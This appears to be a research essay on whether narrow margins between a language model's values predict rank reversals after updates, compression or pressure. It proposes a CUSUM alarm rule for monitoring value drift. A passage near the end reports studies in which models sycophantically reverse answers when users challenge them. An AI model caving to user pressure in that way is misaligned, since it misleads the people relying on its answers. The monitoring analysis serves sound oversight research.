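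The signals have a mixed record even where the theory fits better. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports no false warnings in an experiment on heat-driven sound oscillations, which have a real bifurcation, but the warning time shrank as conditions changed faster. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) found that a 90% detection rate in simulated data came with about 50% false alarms. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that the signals failed to forecast the collapse of honey bee colonies.

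Studying only the pairs that reversed can also make narrowing look more predictive than it is. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated systems that had crossed a threshold purely by chance and found that common warning statistics gave too many false positives. The same would happen with value margins. If we select only the runs of the earlier driftless random walk that are below zero after ten updates, their average margin falls in a straight line from 0.5 to −0.14, or by about 0.06 per update. Anybody who looked back at these reversals would find a steady decline, twice as fast as the drift of −0.03, although no trend existed. To learn whether narrowing predicts reversals, researchers have to follow all the pairs that narrowed, including those that never reversed.

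Margins can fail to warn of sudden changes during training, so early-warning methods may be more useful there. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) cites work by Arnold and Lörch on fine-tuning that makes models misaligned, in which the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly the training data push on the weights, peaked well before the behaviour changed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that a small model temporarily made more errors during a transition, and proposes using statistics on how correct words are distributed as a warning. Neither result concerns the order of a model's values, and only somebody with access to the training run could use the gradient norm.

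### An alarm rule

A practical rule can detect that a margin has narrowed and then use the random-walk formula to judge whether a reversal is likely. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, suits the first task because it adds up small falls that would each look like noise. Suppose that the baseline margin is m₀, the margin after update t is mₜ, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.10, which takes about 200 comparisons of every pair in the five-value set. The running sum is

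Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (m₀ − mₜ) − 0.05)

The 0.05 is an allowance of half a standard error, which stops random errors from building up. The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds 0.5. The table applies the rule to a margin that falls by exactly 0.03 at each update.

| Update | Margin | Fall from baseline | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
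| 4 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.51 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm at the seventh update, about ten updates before the margin would reach zero. A rule that tested each update separately and required a fall of 2.5 standard errors would raise one at the ninth. If the margin never changed, that rule would raise its first false alarm after about 160 updates on average, compared with about 940 for the CUSUM.

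These figures assume an accurate baseline. If the baseline is 0.10 too high, every later measurement will seem to show a fall, and the alarm will sound after about ten updates even though nothing has changed. The baseline should therefore be based on many more comparisons than the later measurements.

Watching all K − 1 adjacent margins brings back the problem of multiple tests. With fifteen independent margins, the first false alarm would come after about 60 updates instead of 940. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.77 restores the original false-alarm rate, but increases the average time to detect a lasting fall of 0.10 from about 10 updates to 16.

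Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that no threshold fully solves this problem. Even when nothing has changed, an alarm system with a finite average time to its first false alarm will eventually raise one, and anyone who stops and reports at that moment will report only false changes. Methods that control the share of false reports however long the monitoring lasts avoid this, but *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) points out that their threshold rises with time, so they can be very slow to detect late changes.

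As a compromise, Dandapanthula and Ramdas limit the error per unit of expected monitoring time, which they call "error over patience". A developer who expects to monitor fifty updates and will accept 0.1 false alarms on average sets the limit at 0.1/50 = 0.002 per update. With fifteen margins, their Bonferroni-type method then sets the detector threshold at 15/0.002 = 7,500. The CUSUM above, expressed in standard errors, is the logarithm of a detector of this kind, so its threshold becomes ln(7,500) = 8.9 standard errors, or 0.89 in log-odds. At that threshold, the CUSUM takes about five updates on average to detect a lasting fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The guarantee doesn't require the fifteen margins to be independent, and neighbouring margins aren't, because they share a value.

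Their other method lowers the threshold when several margins show evidence of change at once. That makes it more sensitive, but a fall in the scale would also set off many alarms together, so the common-factor test is needed when alarms cluster.

The complete rule has four steps:

1. Fix the order on one set of prompts, and measure the baseline margins precisely on another.
2. After each update, repeat the baseline prompts under the same settings, and report every signed adjacent margin with its interval.
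3. Update one CUSUM per margin, with a threshold that allows for the number of margins.
4. When an alarm sounds, collect fresh answers for that pair, test for a common change of scale, and calculate the chance of a reversal over the planned number of updates.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) compares a changed model with a baseline batch by batch. The researcher can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and stopping early doesn't raise the rate of false positives. The researcher can also set a tolerance to ignore changes too small to matter. If a provider updates a model without announcing it, *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data* (Li, Wang and Rinaldo, 2022) provides a method that uses a dated series of comparisons to estimate when Bradley-Terry utilities changed. The method assumes that utilities are constant between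 abrupt changes, so it suits sudden updates better than slow narrowing.

If a single update moves a margin from 0.5 to −0.5, the CUSUM raises an alarm immediately, but the reversal has already happened. Developers can still catch it before users do by testing checkpoints before release. Outsiders usually see only the released versions, so they would learn of it only after release.

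## Evidence on whether small margins reverse more easily

The random-walk formula implies that, for updates of a given size, two values separated by a small margin swap ranks more often than two separated by a large one. A direct test would measure the margins between adjacent values in one model, then check which pairs reversed over several updates to that model. No study published by late 2026 appears to have done this. The evidence is good for single answers, more limited for political opinions and very thin for margins between values.

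### Answers that change after compression

Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. The rounding alters the weights slightly and isn't meant to favour any answer, so compression resembles a single update without drift.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed models with the originals on standard tests. Accuracy usually changed by no more than two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Answers were more likely to change when the model's top two options had similar probabilities. For Llama 2 (70B) on a test of general knowledge, the average gap between those probabilities was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Compressing the model with one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its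 wrong ones.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, ran a similar test on choices between two answers, which are closer to forced choices between values. They used reward models, which give each answer a score, so the preferred answer is the one with the higher score. Compressing eight reward models to 4 bits changed between 1.1% and 12.3% of their decisions on a benchmark of 2,985 pairs. Shewale and colleagues model the chance of a flip as

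P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

Here m is the difference between the two scores before compression, and σ is the standard deviation of the changes that compression makes to such differences. The chance that a decision flips is 31% for a margin of 0.5σ, 16% for σ, and 2.3% for 2σ. The ratio m/σ is the margin measured in typical steps, as in the random-walk model with one update.

Between 88.9% and 100% of the flips involved margins below 2σ, depending on the model and compression method. The table covers four reward models compressed with the same method. Its last two columns are derived from the shares Shewale and colleagues report.

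| Reward model built on | Decisions with a margin below 2σ | Flip rate below 2σ | Flip rate above 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 24.9% | 14.9% | 0.12% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 17.9% | 13.4% | 0.05% |
| Qwen3 (1.7B) | 13.3% | 14.9% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 11.4% | 12.8% | 0% |

Decisions with small margins flipped more than a hundred times as often as the rest, but about 85% of the small-margin decisions stayed the same. Only decisions with margins very close to zero flip about half the time. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined two models that fill in several words at once, and found that compression changed 47% of one model's decisions with a margin below 0.1 and 51% of the other's. Both results fit Buchanan and Foster's remark that unstable preference strength shows up only near indifference.

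The number of flips also depends on how many margins are small. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. For small changes, she derives the approximation

share of decisions that flip ≈ ½ × (density of margins near zero) × (average size of the shift)

The factor of one half is there because only a shift towards zero can flip a decision, and compression pushed margins down about as often as up. If the density is 0.3 per log-odds unit and the average shift is 0.1, about 1.5% of decisions flip. Doubling the density doubles the number of flips, even with shifts of the same size. Felicio's decisions are choices of the next word, but the same reasoning applies to value orders with many near-ties.

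### Which decisions flip, and how many

Margins are better at identifying which decisions will flip than at predicting how many will. In tests by Shewale and colleagues, a randomly chosen flipped decision had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one 92.7% of the time (AUC 0.927). But their formula predicted too many flips for every reward model. Counting the flips on 200 sample problems and assuming the same rate elsewhere gave a better estimate of the overall flip rate, with an average error of 0.99 percentage points, compared with 2.35 for the formula.

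The count was less accurate when the new problems were of a different kind. Shewale and colleagues also used a set of pairs in which one answer was wrong but persuasive, and its margins tended to be wider. The flip rate measured on the ordinary benchmark differed from the rate on this set by 3.40 points, while the formula was off by 0.59. Similarly, a reversal rate measured on one set of values would poorly predict the rate on another set with different margins.

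*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a small model that chooses between options. After the model's top four layers were removed, the original margins still identified the flipped decisions almost perfectly (AUC 0.98), but a straight line fitted to the margins predicted a flip rate that was off by 7.3 points. The percentages from the first-passage formula probably need the same caution as that prediction.

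The straight line also helps show whether margins shrank by a common factor, which reverses none of them, or fell by a constant amount, which reverses the smallest first. When compression only rounded the model's weights, the slope of the line stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, so the margins fell by a roughly constant amount on average rather than by a common factor. The average fall was 0.02 with 8 bits and 1.23 with 3 bits. With 3 bits, however, individual margins were widely scattered around the line.

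### From single answers to a value margin

Many individual answers can flip with almost no change in the margin between two values. One of the reward models changed 119 of its 2,985 decisions after compression, but 60 became wrong and 59 became right, so its accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points. Suppose the pairs had been conflicts between honesty and avoiding harm, with 60 answers switching away from honesty and 59 towards it. The probability of choosing honesty would be almost the same, although the model would have decided 4% of the conflicts differently.

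Averaging over prompts reduces the effect of an update when the shifts it causes are independent across prompts. If an update shifts the log-odds on each of 100 prompts by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 1, their average shifts with a standard deviation of only 0.1. A shift common to all the prompts moves the average by its full size. Random rounding is therefore a milder test of value margins than training that consistently favours one value.

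The formula Shewale and colleagues used also failed in the test that most resembles a forced choice between values. They asked three language models to name the better of two answers, "A" or "B", and averaged the log-odds over both orders of the answers. For Qwen2.5 (3B), the formula predicted that one compression method would flip 23.6% of decisions, but 37.6% flipped. In this kind of test, some decisions with margins of 3σ to 5σ also flipped, although the formula predicts almost no flips at those margins.

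*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studies a model's preferences between numbers when no answer is wrong. In one experiment, the researchers made the same edit to the model's internal activations just before it answered each of eighteen prompts, and measured the margin of 17 over 15. The edit lowered the margin on every prompt, by 0.28 on average. On one prompt, the margin fell from 0.39 to −0.03 and the answer changed from 17 to 15. On the other seventeen, the margin had started at 3.0 or more, so a fall of 0.28 would have left 17 well ahead.

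As the researchers increased the strength of the edit on the first prompt, the margin moved gradually towards zero, but the answer switched all at once, between strengths of 0.875 and 1. By interpolation, the margin reached zero at a strength of about 0.93. The researchers had chosen this prompt because its answer switched, so the experiment can illustrate how a near-tie reverses but can't show how often near-ties do.

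Compression can also narrow margins without changing any answers. *HiFA4* (2026) compares a model with two compressed versions on questions that all three answered correctly. One compressed version had noticeably smaller gaps between its top two options. *HiFA4* interprets this as a loss of robustness. That is plausible given the results above, but finding smaller gaps is not the same as observing a later flip.

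### Political opinions under pressure

Retraining usually pushes a model in a particular direction. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how firmly models hold opinions learned in successive stages of training. They used survey questions that the majorities of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, answer differently. From these they built eleven training sets, raising the share of one group's answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

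Liu and colleagues trained three base models in five ways, all starting with supervised fine-tuning. One stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, with GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers), or with both in either order. Each checkpoint's agreement score is the share of its answers that matched one group's majority, counting only answers that matched either group's majority. The researchers call a checkpoint neutral if its score is between 0.4 and 0.6.

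They then tried to push each checkpoint towards the other group with five interventions. Two use prompts, one adjusts the model's activations while it answers, and two change its weights. The flip rate is the share of answers matching the preferred group that switched to the other group's answer. The table shows the prompt-based and weight-changing interventions for Llama 3.1 (8B) on questions that divide the parties, after two stages of training.

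| After first stage | After last stage | Checkpoints | Milder prompt | Stronger prompt | Weight change 1 | Weight change 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 3 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Neutral | Democratic | 15 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Neutral | Republican | 15 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Republican | Republican | 23 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Democratic | Democratic | 20 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
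| Republican | Neutral | 2 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Democratic | Neutral | 4 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Republican | Democratic | 8 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Democratic | Republican | 9 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

Some of these results are what we would expect if weak preferences reverse more easily. Checkpoints that were neutral after both stages flipped on 21% of answers under the weaker prompt and 58% under the stronger one, while those that leaned Republican after both stages flipped on 0% and 2%. However, the neutral figures average only three checkpoints, whose rates under the stronger prompt ranged from 26% to 83%.

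Other checkpoints had the same neutral score but rarely flipped. Those that ended neutral after a clear first preference had average flip rates of 7% or less under both prompts, although one flipped on 16% of answers under the stronger prompt. This group had only six checkpoints, but another 21 with a third stage of training were even more stable, averaging 4% or less. Among three-stage checkpoints that started neutral, those that ended up leaning Democratic flipped more under the stronger prompt (54%) than those that stayed neutral (38%).

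Liu and colleagues conclude that the current score alone does not indicate how stable a preference is. The first stage of training mattered more for how checkpoints responded to the prompts. Under the stronger prompt, checkpoints with a neutral first stage flipped 33% to 38% of their answers on average, depending on the base model, compared with 5% to 17% for checkpoints with a clear first preference, whether or not later training had changed that preference.

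When the interventions changed the weights, their effect depended on whether later training had changed the first preference. The first weight change flipped 59% and 48% of answers in the checkpoints that had switched sides, compared with 1% or less in those that had kept their side. This intervention cancels half of the last training stage, so part of the difference is arithmetic. Suppose one model's margin went from −2 to 1 in the last stage and another's went from 0.5 to 1. If the margin changes in proportion to the weights, cancelling half of the stage moves the first model's margin to −0.5 and the second's only to 0.75. Models with equal margins can therefore respond very differently to the same intervention.

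### An agreement score is not a margin

Liu and colleagues scored agreement over many questions, so a neutral score can reflect either indifference or a mixture of firm answers in opposite directions. They measured confidence separately, on a scale from 0 for evenly spread probabilities to 1 for certainty. With a balanced training set, confidence was below 0.25 after supervised fine-tuning alone, but above 0.9 after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO and then GRPO. On a question with two options, a confidence of 0.25 corresponds to a margin of about 1.3 log-odds, and 0.9 to about 4.3. Checkpoints with similar agreement scores can therefore have very different margins on individual questions.

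This might explain why some neutral checkpoints were so stable, since a model that first learned only one group's answers may still answer each question firmly after later training. But confidence doesn't explain the differences among the three checkpoints that were neutral after both stages. Under the stronger prompt, the one trained with DPO flipped 65% of its answers and the one trained with GRPO flipped 26%. Yet confidence at a balanced mixture averaged about 0.7 across the three base models after DPO, and was only 0.37 for Llama after GRPO. If small margins on individual questions were the main cause of flips, the GRPO checkpoint should have flipped more. Two checkpoints are too few to settle this, and the confidence figures also cover questions unrelated to party.

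### How much opposing data a reversal takes

The experiments on removing a preference more clearly support a link between its strength and how hard it is to reverse. Liu and colleagues started from eleven checkpoints with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99, and trained each one further on every mixture of answers. Under DPO, a balanced mixture left the checkpoints close to where they started. The stronger the original preference, the larger the share of opposing answers needed to bring the model back to neutral.

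Some preferences were too strong to remove. When DPO and then GRPO followed the supervised stage, four of the eleven Llama checkpoints did not reach a neutral score on any final mixture, and neither did five Qwen3 (8B) checkpoints and eight OLMo 2 (7B) checkpoints.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning, however, removed every preference, including the strongest. All the checkpoints crossed the neutral point when the mixture was between 40% and 60% Democratic. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was forty times as high for supervised fine-tuning as for DPO, so some of the difference may come from the size of the steps rather than the method. The result also fits the random-walk model, in which a large margin offers little protection against a much larger update.

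### Confidence when a user disagrees

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites research in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?". If small margins make reversals more likely, a model's confidence in its first answer should help predict which answers it will reverse.

Testing this requires a control without pressure, because a model that samples its answers can change them by chance. If a model chooses one of two options with probability P, the probability that its second answer differs from its first is 2P(1 − P). That is 47% for a margin of 0.5, 21% for a margin of 2 and 3.5% for a margin of 4. Researchers who counted only changed answers would find that small margins reverse more often even if the models ignored the user. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which compares the methods of earlier studies, notes that one study of ten models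 had no such control.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reads the model's final answer from the logits instead of sampling it. The researchers asked a question with four options, challenged the model's answer without giving any new information, let it reply freely and then recorded its final choice. They used confidence in the first answer as the baseline for predicting changes. Adding information from the model's hidden states (its internal activations) raised the AUC by 0.04 to 0.06 in three of four runs. The margin of the first answer therefore doesn't capture everything that determines whether the model will change its answer, though it apparently doesn't miss much.

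*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses hidden states to predict changes over repeated follow-up questions. According to its subtitle, *Not One Belief* (2026) is about confidence signals that diverge, so the result may depend on how researchers measure confidence.

High confidence may not protect an answer from a user who contradicts it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites a 2025 study by Kumaran and colleagues in which models were overconfident in their first answers but also overreacted to contradiction. A challenge can shift the log-odds by much more than compression does, which may be enough to reverse even a wide margin. Most of this research uses questions with correct answers. A model may change its answer to correct a factual error, but there is no clear equivalent when it chooses between honesty and privacy.

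### Do larger value margins predict behaviour?

Tim's study on LessWrong uses margins between values, but tests them in a new setting rather than after an update. His fits predicted held-out choices with 62.4% to 88.1% accuracy, and the differences may partly reflect the size of the margins. Even predictions from the true utilities would be right only 62.2% of the time if every margin were 0.5, and 88.1% of the time if every margin were 2.

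Tim then tested whether the margins predicted behaviour in longer conversations. An AI auditor talked with four models over several turns, and an automated grader scored from 1 to 10 how strongly each model expressed the two values in a pair. The value with the higher fitted utility received the higher score more often than chance, and the predictions were more accurate for pairs with larger margins. They were least accurate for GPT-4.1-mini, probably because its margins were smaller, including its margin for dramatic craft over narrative restraint.

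The test used only twenty pairs of values and sampled each pair four times. If each conversation counted as one forced choice, a value with a margin of 1 would win fewer than three of the four conversations 29% of the time. Tim also selected pairs on which the fits predicted strong preferences and large differences between models, so the results are of little use for judging near-ties.

In another experiment, he rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values that a model ranked highly. Across all four models, this did not reduce refusals. Training may have given the models rules about refusal that override their other priorities. A large margin measured on ordinary questions may therefore not apply to requests that trigger such a rule.

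The only figures for adjacent values in successive releases come from the judge's ratings in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, and they show no clear pattern. Some near-ties reversed and others kept their order, but two much wider gaps also reversed. The ratings cover only two releases from each developer, so they can't show whether a gap had been narrowing before it reversed.
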